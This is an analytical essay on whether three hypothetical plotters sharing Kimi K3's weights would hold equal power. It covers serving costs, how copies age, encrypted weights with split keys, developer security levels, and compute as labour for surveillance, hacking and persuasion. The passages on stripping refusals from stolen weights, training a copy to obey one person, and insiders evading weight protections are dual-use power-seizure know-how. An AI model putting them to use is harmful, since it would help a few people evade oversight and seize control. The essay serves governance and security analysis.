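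Speed varies much more. DeepInfra, which also sells access to K3, reproduces measurements that Artificial Analysis made of nine companies in November 2026. Nebius delivered about 228 tokens a second, while Moonshot, the slowest of the nine, delivered 47. Users waited about 10 seconds for an answer to begin with Nebius and 55 seconds with Moonshot. All nine charged the same price, $15 per million tokens of output.

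OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to whichever company the customer prefers, and its page *Kimi K3* shows a wider spread. In November the page had 28 listings from 19 providers, with output prices from $9.50 to $22.50 per million tokens and speeds from 22 to 150 tokens a second. The busiest listing handled 14 percent of the traffic, and 11 listings handled less than 1 percent each.

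Moonshot made Kimi K3, but that gave it no lasting advantage in running the model. It had the weights before anyone else, along with the people who trained the model, and still ran short of chips. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after the July 16 launch because it lacked compute. By November, other companies were running the model nearly five times as fast as Moonshot was.

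Free weights did not make K3 cheap to use. DeepInfra puts the median price of open-weight models at $1.84 per million output tokens, about an eighth of what Moonshot charges for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, and concludes that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for closed models. Hardware is probably much of the reason, since every provider has to pay for it even when the weights are free. A clause in K3's license on selling the model as a service may also help keep prices up.

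The release equalized access as well as answer quality. Moonshot can no longer cut anyone off from K3, and a user who dislikes one provider can switch to another in minutes. Anyone without chips can rent time from someone who has them. This weakens any simple version of the compute claim, because a person does not need to own a data center as long as several competing owners are willing to sell computing time.

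That condition is the weak point in applying the test to the partners. Nebius has no reason to stop Databricks from running K3, whereas the executive may have a strong reason to stop the minister from running a model. Commercial providers also want more customers, so they publish prices and accept customers they don't know. The release shows that holders of the same weights can get the same answers, but in very different volumes. It can't show whether a partner with the smaller volume would have enough to deter the others.

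### What the file leaves out

A partner who plugs in the drive and finds a 1.56 TB list of numbers still lacks several things that the executive's company has.

**Serving software.** A program has to load the weights, spread them over the chips and keep track of conversations. For K3, the vLLM team had to redesign part of its memory management, and it could start early because Moonshot shared the design before the release. The user with the H200s still found that vLLM loaded about 130 GB per chip instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for conversations. The user switched to another free program and fixed two faults in the setup, after which the model started from cold in 13 minutes. All of this software was public, but a company that keeps its best model secret probably keeps the software that runs it secret too.

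**Tools.** To do a job and not just answer questions, a model needs a program that lets it search files, run code and check the results. Moonshot recommends its own, called Kimi Code. These programs may be easy to replace. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 72.9 on the company's in-house coding test with Kimi Code and 73.7 with a rival's program, Claude Code. But Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

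**Data.** Nobody can recover all of the training data from the weights. NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own site, gives "Undisclosed" for the size of the training data and for how Moonshot collected and labeled it.

**Training methods.** The final stages of K3's training relied on a large apparatus that is not in the file. Genaiassembling's summary of the technical report describes 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model could practice tasks and Moonshot could test it. Moonshot also trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of effort, and then trained K3 to combine what they had learned. Someone with a copy of K3's weights can read about these teachers but does not have them. Moonshot did publish more than most companies do. According to a set of research notes, *Kimi K3*, the company separately released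 six engineering packages, including the sandbox platform.

**The minister needs skilled staff.** Someone has to notice that each chip is loading 130 GB and know that it should be loading 98. The model could take over some of this work, since Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work speeding up low-level code. But the minister has to get the model running before it can help.

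Some of these gaps are easier for a partner to close than others. Software, tools and training data are files, so a well-advised minister would demand copies of them along with the weights. Engineers are harder to share, because the ten people who know the system best can't work for all three partners at once, and they may be loyal to the executive who hired them. The minister could recruit others, but they would need time to learn the system, and the executive would probably hear about the recruiting.

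### What a thief would gain

Writers on security have asked a similar question about weight thieves, who are in much the same position as a partner who has only the drive. Banerjee goes through the possible motives for theft in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post.

Banerjee expects little profit from selling access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If OpenAI had not yet released the stolen model, the thief might have a brief opportunity, but OpenAI could then release its best model at a lower price. The K3 figures support Banerjee's point about chips. They also suggest that a developer can undercut others who hold its weights only if it has more compute than they do, as OpenAI does and Moonshot didn't.

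Banerjee also doubts that weights would teach a thief much about how to build the next model. They reveal the architecture (how the layers fit together) but little else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which a thief could then ask it about. A thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets.

The reasons for stealing weights apply more directly to the partners. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then use it for mass surveillance or for designing weapons. The minister could do the same, and also train the copy to put the minister's orders above everyone else's. This retraining takes far less compute than building the model did, but more than running it.

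Banerjee thinks the most valuable weights to steal would be those of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a future model that makes OpenAI's researchers five times as productive. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way. The thief would need researchers and chips to benefit, so the model would be worth much more to a rival government with its own laboratories than to a minister with one server.

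The minister could also sell the weights to another state. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more but is skeptical, since nobody would pay much for a closed model if free ones are only a couple of months behind. The minister might still find a buyer, or threaten to give the weights away. The threat requires no compute, and carrying it out would hurt an executive whose power depends on being one of the few people with the model. But it works only once, and the minister would lose the same advantage.

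### How a copy ages

A copy of a model's weights can start to fall behind newer models within months. By mid-November 2026, 16 weeks after K3's weights came out, Artificial Analysis had marked K3 as deprecated and was recommending Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives the new model a score of 46 on a harder version of the Intelligence Index. It lists the original K3 only at its lowest effort setting, with a score of 17, so the two scores don't show how much better the new model is.

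Anyone who can train the next model will overtake those who only have a copy of the current model's weights. Training requires compute, data, methods and staff, which the copy doesn't include. The minister could insist on a copy of each new version, but these may come every few months, and an executive who controls the training resources could withhold any of them. The minister might not know that a new version exists.

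The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models since January had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, adds an October estimate for cyber skills. In that estimate, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

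These lags suggest that a secret copy of the best closed model would stay ahead of what the public can download for about four months on average overall, and for six or seven months in breaking into computers. After that, the minister's copy would be no better than a free model. By then it would already have been behind the executive's newest model for some time.

The lag also depends on the skill. K3 was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, but it did much worse on a simulated cyberattack with many steps, reaching step 17 on average while the leading American models reached 28.5, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The partners would also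 be running their copies without safeguards, so this comparison is more relevant to them than one with safeguards on.

The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because Epoch's scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. A gap in points also doesn't convert reliably into a gap in months. The average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on the index, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

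Cloutier and colleagues add that developers can train their models for well-known tests. K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still find Fable more useful. They also think the gap moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next jump. By their measure, open models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and less than five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An average over a few months can easily cover only part of a cycle.

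Two further problems suggest that the lag between the partners would be longer than the public lag. Companies hold models back before release, so their staff may be months ahead of anything that Epoch can test. Cloutier and colleagues point out that the public could not use GPT-4 until 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Open developers also catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They can do that because the leading companies sell access to their models, but the executive wouldn't have to sell the minister any access.

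More basically, Epoch measures developers who are trying to catch up with the leader. Moonshot and Z.ai stay a few months behind because they keep training. A partner who can't train falls another month behind with every month that passes.

An open-weight model more than half a year behind the leading models in cyber skills could still break into software that millions of people use, as long as they had not yet received the latest security fixes. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers gave one such model, GLM-5.3, the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An old copy of the weights in the minister's hands would be most dangerous to whichever partner is slow to update its software.

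## Encrypted weights and the people who hold the keys

An old copy of the weights is dangerous only if its holder can read the file. The equality claim, which starts from the premise that copying weights costs almost nothing, also assumes that the holder can read them. Encrypted weights cost just as little to copy, but if the executive's engineers encrypted the model before handing out the drives, the minister has a terabyte of what looks like random noise, and a second copy would be just as unreadable.

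Encrypting the file would not be enough for the executive, because in practice a machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. It is possible to calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judges this not yet practical at the scale AI needs. The decrypted weights therefore have to be in some machine's memory, where its administrators could normally copy them. Confidential computing uses hardware features to prevent those administrators from reading that memory.

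### How a chip gets the key

1. The developer encrypts the weights. The file can then sit in ordinary storage, because nobody can read it without the key.
2. The developer puts the key in a key service, a separate system that stores keys and releases them only under written rules.
3. A server in the data center starts a program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read.
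4. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of that program and signs it with a secret built into the hardware. The signed statement, called an attestation, shows that the hardware is genuine and which program it is running.
5. The key service checks the attestation against its rules. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only that sealed environment can open.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the sealed environment and runs the model.

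The sealed part has to include the accelerators. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a protected region of the accelerator's memory that the hardware prevents cloud administrators from accessing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for this protection in three generations of the company's chips, starting with the generation that includes the H100. Google's own AI chips did not yet support it when *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* appeared. If a developer runs its model on several kinds of chip, the weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected kind.

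The partners would also have to trust the program in the sealed environment, since it handles the readable weights and could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party read the source code. One party then builds the program from that code, and the others repeat the build and compare results. If the versions are identical, nobody has added anything that isn't in the code. The minister and the commander would each need their own engineers for this.

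### Who can issue the key

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner writes the rules for releasing the key, a key-release authority applies them, and the site's operator runs the machines without seeing readable weights. The operator can still switch the machines off, cut the network or refuse to start the program. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for companies that want to install their models on customers' premises, but the same division of roles would matter a great deal to three conspirators who each held one of them.

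Suppose the executive's company runs the key service and the commander's troops seize the data center. The commander has the chips and the encrypted file but cannot restart the model without the executive's approval. The executive can approve a restart but has nowhere to run the model. The encryption resembles the permissive action link on a warhead, except that one key can control access to every copy of the file.

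With encryption, anyone who can erase the only key can destroy the weights without first finding the drives. Erasing it makes every copy unusable at once, including the one in the attic. The executive could do this from an office in a few minutes.

It may be hard to say who holds the key, though. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that with a key service, nobody needs to know the key to decrypt the weights. They need permission under the service's rules, so whoever can change those rules has control. That person may be an administrator the minister has never heard of. The executive could depend on that administrator much as the Soviet defense minister depended on his officers in August 1991.

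### A key that takes two of three partners

The partners might refuse to let any one of them control the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that a chosen number of shares is enough to recover it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If any two of three shares should be enough, the shares are points on a straight line that encodes the secret, and any two of them determine the line.

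Suppose the key is the number 42. A trusted device picks a random slope, say 7, which gives the line y = 42 + 7x. The executive receives the point (1, 49), the minister (2, 56), and the commander (3, 63). The device then erases the key and the slope.

Together, the minister and the commander can work out that the line rises by 7 at each step, so going back two steps from 56 gives them the key, 42. The minister alone has one point, and a line through one point can cross x = 0 at any height, so every key is still possible. Real keys can have 78 digits, and real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

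If the commander dies, the executive and the minister can still unlock the model together. But each now has a veto, which neither had when the other could turn to the commander. If another share is lost, nobody can unlock the model. The partners could leave spare shares with deputies, but then shares could be stolen from more people.

Any two of the three partners can unlock the model without the third. If the commander flees abroad with one share, that share alone can't unlock anything, and the other two partners can carry on. It is more serious if the commander stays and sides with the executive, because the split protects the minister from one rival but not from two working together.

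**Someone coerces a partner.** An outsider who forces the minister to hand over a share still can't decrypt the model, because that takes two of the three shares. If the executive does the same, the executive has two shares and no longer needs anyone's agreement. A partner therefore has to overpower only one of the others to decrypt the model. The partners could require all three shares, but then any of them could block the rest, and the model could be lost if one of them died.

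The key also has to stay split after its first use. If two partners combine their shares on an ordinary laptop, whoever controls the laptop may keep the whole key. To prevent this, they would have to combine the shares inside a sealed environment that runs a program all three had checked.

They would also have to agree how long an approval lasts. If the machines need the key only when they start, one approval by two partners might last for months. The executive who runs the data center could use the model during that time, even if the others objected. If every approval expired after a day, the minister and the commander could stop the executive by both refusing to renew it. Even then, the key would not determine who gives the running model its orders.

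### Weights tied to a chip, and weights built into one

A stricter design does without an outside key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that generate their own keys and never release them. A file encrypted with such a key can be decrypted only on the chip that generated the key, so a partner who wants the model has to take the hardware.

This is awkward in practice because accelerators break, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least eight of them. The owner will want some way to move the model to replacements, and whoever controls that procedure is again the person who issues keys.

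Storing the key is another problem because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the sealed environment in some current systems has no lasting storage of its own. One workaround is to leave the environment running permanently and keep the key in its memory. If the minister then cut the power, the model would stop and the key could be erased for good.

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, builds a model's weights into a chip's circuits. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by co-founder Bajic, announces its first product, the HC1 chip, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, fast enough to produce a 3,000-word memo in a quarter of a second. Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy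 Taalas.

Each of these chips would contain both the model and the hardware to run it, so a partner with a box of them would not need a key that someone else could withhold. *AI baked into silicon* points out that nobody can revoke access to such a chip or update it after manufacture. The partners could count the chips, hide them and divide them equally, which makes them much more like nuclear warheads than a file of weights is.

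But the chips would become outdated just as a file of weights does, and their owners could do less to update them. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the HC1 can run only the one model, although Taalas lets users adjust it with small sets of extra weights. K3 has 350 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so at the HC1's density it would take roughly 350 chips. Bajic promises a denser second-generation chip for the winter, with one of the leading models on it. Few interior ministers could make such chips themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the HC1 came from a TSMC production line.

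### How well developers protect weights now

These locks work only if nobody has already taken a readable copy. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing model weights and set out five levels of protection. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND put the cost of running stolen weights at under half a cent per thousand tokens, but that figure is realistic only for a thief who can rent chips.

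In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working toward level 5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. She also mentioned that some researchers still had weights on their laptops (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading developers at roughly level 3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one level 4 measure, and that an unauthorized group had used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April. Reaching a model is less serious than taking its weights, because the company can close the account afterward.

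The most recent assessment is slightly worse. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had called its own security insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers, and said no leading developer did better.

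A minister who controls a state's intelligence services has capabilities much closer to those of a state attacker than to those of a criminal gang. The minister therefore has a fair chance of getting the weights against level 3 security, even if the executive doesn't agree to share them. So for now, the premise that weights are easy to copy is closer to the truth than the technology for locking them would suggest. The executive could tighten security, but Rosen warns that isolating systems and restricting staff access may slow the development of new models. An executive whose advantage depends on having the newest model may not accept the delay.

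### Insiders, earlier copies and weaknesses in cryptography

Stronger security might keep the minister's spies out, but it would do less to stop the executive. Companies design their controls to catch disloyal employees, but here the possible traitor is the executive, who employs the people running those controls. NVIDIA says confidential computing does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

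A simpler problem is that readable copies may survive from before the weights were encrypted. Weights are normally readable during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is in place, and warn that an insecure backup may defeat the whole arrangement. The executive can promise that no readable copy is left, but the minister has no good way to check. A split key could therefore constrain the minister and the commander but not the executive, who could have secretly kept a readable copy. The partners could guard against this better with their next model if they trained it inside a sealed environment from the start and all three had checked the program.

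The locks also depend on cryptography to encrypt the file, sign the attestation and deliver the key. Mehta cites US officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Faisal describes a December 2, 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

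Signatures and key delivery may be most at risk, since post-quantum methods mainly replace the methods used for those. Outsiders can't be sure because the discoveries are secret. Some products have already begun to adopt post-quantum methods. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* describes a March 2026 service that protects weights and exchanges keys with a post-quantum method.

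Stronger encryption on the next version does not protect a file that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, and the minister could do the same with each new version of the model. If the encryption fails after two years, the minister will have a readable model that is two years old. The partner with the best chance of breaking it sooner is probably the one who can use a strong model and a great many chips to work on the problem.

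## How compute turns equal weights into unequal power

Suppose the encryption fails, or the partners never used any, and all three can read the same Kimi K3 file. Suppose also that the minister has 64 H100e in the ministry's basement, the commander has 10,000 at an army base, and the executive has a million in several data centers. These numbers are invented but plausible. The executive can ask the model thousands of times as many questions as the minister, and the compute claim depends on how much of an advantage that is.

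### From chips to workdays

A token takes about two operations per active parameter. To estimate how fast a set of chips can run a model, divide the operations the chips perform by the operations each token needs:

tokens per second = (chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the partners use 20 percent of this capacity. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes 208 billion operations. The minister's 64 H100e perform 2.56 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, enough for about 123,000 tokens a second, or 10.6 billion a day.

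Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) suggests a way to convert a token count such as 10.6 billion into human work. It uses software tasks from METR, which evaluates AI models and measures how long the same tasks take people. On a task that takes a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour workday corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

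| Partner | H100e | Tokens a day | Human workdays per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | 64 | 10.6 billion | 1,300 to 13,000 |
| Commander | 10,000 | 1.7 trillion | 210,000 to 2.1 million |
| Executive | 1,000,000 | 166 trillion | 21 million to 210 million |

The executive gets 15,625 times as much work out of the file as the minister does, which is the ratio of their chips. That ratio holds even if the 20 percent figure or the conversion to workdays is wrong, as long as the error is the same for both. Even at the low end, though, the minister's basement machine room would do as much work as 1,300 people do in a day.

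### Why real speeds are lower

The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, got 147 tokens a second. The formula gives almost 31,000. Much of the difference comes from memory speed, which the formula doesn't include.

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from its memory before it can calculate with them, and the fetching often takes longer than the calculating. If the minister's 64 H100e are actual H100s, each can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so together they can read about 214. When many conversations run at once, together they use nearly all of K3's blocks, so the chips have to read the whole 1.56 TB file to add one token to each conversation. This takes about 7 milliseconds, so each conversation gets about 137 tokens a second. To reach 123,000 tokens a second in total, the minister would need to run about 900 conversations at once.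 The chips have enough memory for that many, at about 4 GB each, but the minister may not have enough useful work to fill them.

The H200 user sent only 54 requests at once. Lambda's two servers, which handled 32 at once, generated almost 26 million tokens a day, which at Epoch's rate is the work of 3 to 32 people. A minister who runs the model this way gets about as much work from it as from the staff of a small office, which is less than even a small ministry would do.

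A model reads more efficiently than it writes, because it can process thousands of tokens of a document in one pass over the weights. A partner who uses it to search intercepted mail will therefore get closer to the formula's figure than one who uses it to write long plans.

Long conversations also require computation that the formula leaves out. K3 saves computation by using only a few of its blocks for each token, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this does nothing to reduce the computation that long contexts require. That matters for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and have to keep the whole history in context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95 percent of what an agent needs at each step is text that the model has already processed.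 A partner without enough memory to keep the records of that processing has to repeat it.

The partners' chips may also differ in memory and links, which H100e leaves out. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index for Epoch that counts both. Li uses this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore do more inference per H100e, and the executive is more likely to have them.

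Most of these corrections make the minister's position worse than the table suggests, but the limit on the speed of a single line of thought does not. Extra chips do little to raise that speed, because each token depends on the one before it and the chips lose time exchanging results. 杨 (2026), in *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理*, reports that Nvidia's engineers got K3 to write 842 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300 chips. That is about 100 times the speed of human thought, which Epoch puts at 380 words a minute. The executive's million H100e could not make one conversation thousands of times faster. If the minister needs one adviser who thinks very quickly, a small machine room is almost as good as a large one.

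### How many digital workers a company could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the same kind of calculation to estimate that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

The researchers first used two methods to estimate how many tokens GPT-5 processed each day. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models. At 5 to 30 percent of capacity, those chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many active parameters GPT-5 has, but a guess of 50 to 300 billion gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate started from ChatGPT's users, who probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens per message, and adding a quarter to the total for businesses that connect to the model directly, gives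 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

They then divided by the number of tokens in a day's work. The METR tasks suggest 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. The estimate of 7 million is a compromise between these methods. A different method, which compares OpenAI's chips with the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

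So the number depends heavily on what counts as a day's work, and the word "worker" overstates what the AI can do. The comparison covers only tasks that AI can already do. Most jobs include something the model can't do, so a company with 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

The estimate is also more than a year old. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projected that the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic would grow about fourfold over the year. If nothing else had changed, that growth would have raised the estimate from 7 million workers to 28 million.

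Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid the problem of memory speed by starting from the supply of high-bandwidth memory. They estimate how many GB300 chips could be supplied with the memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The longer study behind their article, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes, gives 33 to 171 million agents running the best models. Working day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These totals are for the whole world's supply, and no single company or plotter would have all of it.

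Other estimates assume fewer copies that run faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, using 6 percent of its compute. *Counting AGIs* quotes an older calculation of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 writing 10 words a second each. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects that the chips used to train a model could run "millions of instances of it" afterward. Whichever partner controls the training cluster therefore also controls a very large reserve of labor, which becomes available when training stops.

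Forethought's range is the widest, at 1 million to 10 billion copies by 2030. Ordinary uncertainty about each number in the formula is enough to produce this 10,000-fold range. Epoch's assumptions about GPT-5 varied sixfold for active parameters, sixfold for the share of capacity in use and 33-fold for the tokens in a day's work. Multiplied together, these put the extremes about 1,200 times apart, even for a model already in use. A forecast also depends on how fast compute grows. Over five years, it would grow about 100-fold at 2.5 times a year and about 1,000-fold at 4 times a year.

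Efficiency gains also add uncertainty. In the Epoch AI summaries, the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and better serving software, which can help anyone who holds the weights. The rest comes from better models, which don't help a minister with a frozen copy of K3.

### Paying for better answers

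A partner can also use extra compute to improve the answer to a single question, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. This weakens the premise that every copy has the same capability, since a partner with more compute can get better answers from the same weights.

For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, solved 71 percent of the problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students when it tried each problem once. With the same weights, the score rose to 86.7 percent when the model tried each problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer. But this gain of about 16 percentage points required 64 times as much compute.

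Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one succeeded, as in hacking, where the attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. K3 completed the simulated cyberattack in one attempt out of ten, so if attempts are independent, 22 of them would give it a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that succeeds six times out of ten would need about three attempts for the same chance. A partner with an old copy of a model and plenty of chips could therefore partly make up for the copy's age by running more attempts. In practice, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, or the owner of a real network might notice an early attempt and fix the vulnerability.

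Compute is less useful when nobody can check the answer. If the minister asks K3 a hundred times whether the commander can be trusted, the most common answer may be a mistake the model makes often.

### When more labor means more power

Extra labor gives a partner more power only if there is useful work left that the model can do, and if doing more of it weakens the partner's rivals or protects the partner from them. For example, a million extra clerks would not have saved the Soviet plotters in August 1991, because the plotters lacked officers willing to obey them.

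Neither is certain. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. If one copy can't do a job well enough, a thousand copies making similar mistakes may not be able to either.

Large numbers of workers are also hard to organize. Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If so, the same is probably true of a plot in which thousands of agents make plans that have to fit together.

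Economists have a simple way to describe how much an advantage in resources helps. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning from what each puts into the fight. Gordon Tullock used a well-known version to study lobbying, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to war. For the executive and the minister it would be:

executive's chance of winning = Eᵐ ÷ (Eᵐ + Mᵐ)

E and M are the amounts of compute that the executive and the minister put into the contest, and m describes how decisive an advantage in compute is. Economists developed the function for money and soldiers, so using it for compute is an assumption.

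If the executive has nine times as much compute as the minister and m is 1, the executive's chance of winning is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 percent. If m is 2, it is 81 ÷ (81 + 1), or about 99 percent. The compute claim is therefore true when m is 1 or more. If m is 0.3, the nine-to-one advantage shrinks to about 1.9 to one, and the executive wins about 66 percent of the time. As m approaches 0, each side's chance approaches 50 percent and the equality claim becomes true, because the number of chips no longer matters.

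The partners' actual holdings are much less equal than nine to one:

| m | 9 to 1 | Commander against minister (156 to 1) | Executive against minister (15,625 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Each figure is the chance that the side with more compute wins. With an m of 0.3, the minister has a reasonable chance against a rival with nine times the compute, but only a 1 in 20 chance against the executive.

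### What the exponent means in practice

Suppose both sides are looking for the best plan, each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of ideas, and the side with the best draw wins. If the executive makes nine draws for each one the minister makes, the executive wins 90 percent of the time, which is the same result the formula gives when m is 1.

However, copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. If nine times as many attempts produce only about twice as many different ideas, the executive's chance falls to about two in three, close to the result when m is 0.3. The exponent m can also be higher than 1. The engineer Frederick Lanchester argued during the First World War that when every soldier can fire at every enemy, an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. Something similar might happen if thousands of agents attacked the same few servers while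 the defender's agents were busy repairing the damage.

The tasks involved in holding power probably differ a great deal in this respect, and for some of them m changes as compute grows.

For surveillance, the commander's advantage in compute over the minister matters a great deal, while the executive's advantage over the commander matters rather little. If each person produces about 20,000 tokens of calls and messages a day, 100,000 officials produce 2 billion. At the formula's speed, the minister's 64 H100e could have the model read all of that five times over. A country of 50 million people produces a trillion tokens a day, of which the minister could read only 1 percent. The commander could just manage to read everything once. The executive could read it 166 times, but the repeat readings would add much less than the first.

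Running the state without its officials is similar. If 500,000 civil servants refused to work for the new rulers, the minister's chips could replace at most 13,000 of them, even if the model could do their jobs. The commander's chips could replace between 210,000 and all 500,000, and any capacity beyond that would go unused.

Breaking into computers looks more like a race to find the same flaws. Having more copies search in parallel makes it more likely that the executive finds them first. This suggests that m is around 1 while many flaws remain, and lower when only a few are left.

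Persuasion probably has a low m when only a few people matter. If the outcome depends on twenty garrison commanders, a partner needs twenty well-prepared conversations. A small cluster is enough to prepare them, and a larger one would not make the commanders listen longer or forget how the partner has treated them. Persuading a whole population takes more copies of the model, though people can read only so many messages a day. Strategic advice probably also has a low m, because the minister can follow only one plan at a time.

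The exponent for AI research is the hardest to assign. In any one week, coordination problems may limit what a partner gains from more chips. But research results accumulate, so the small lead that Forethought worries about could still grow into a large one.

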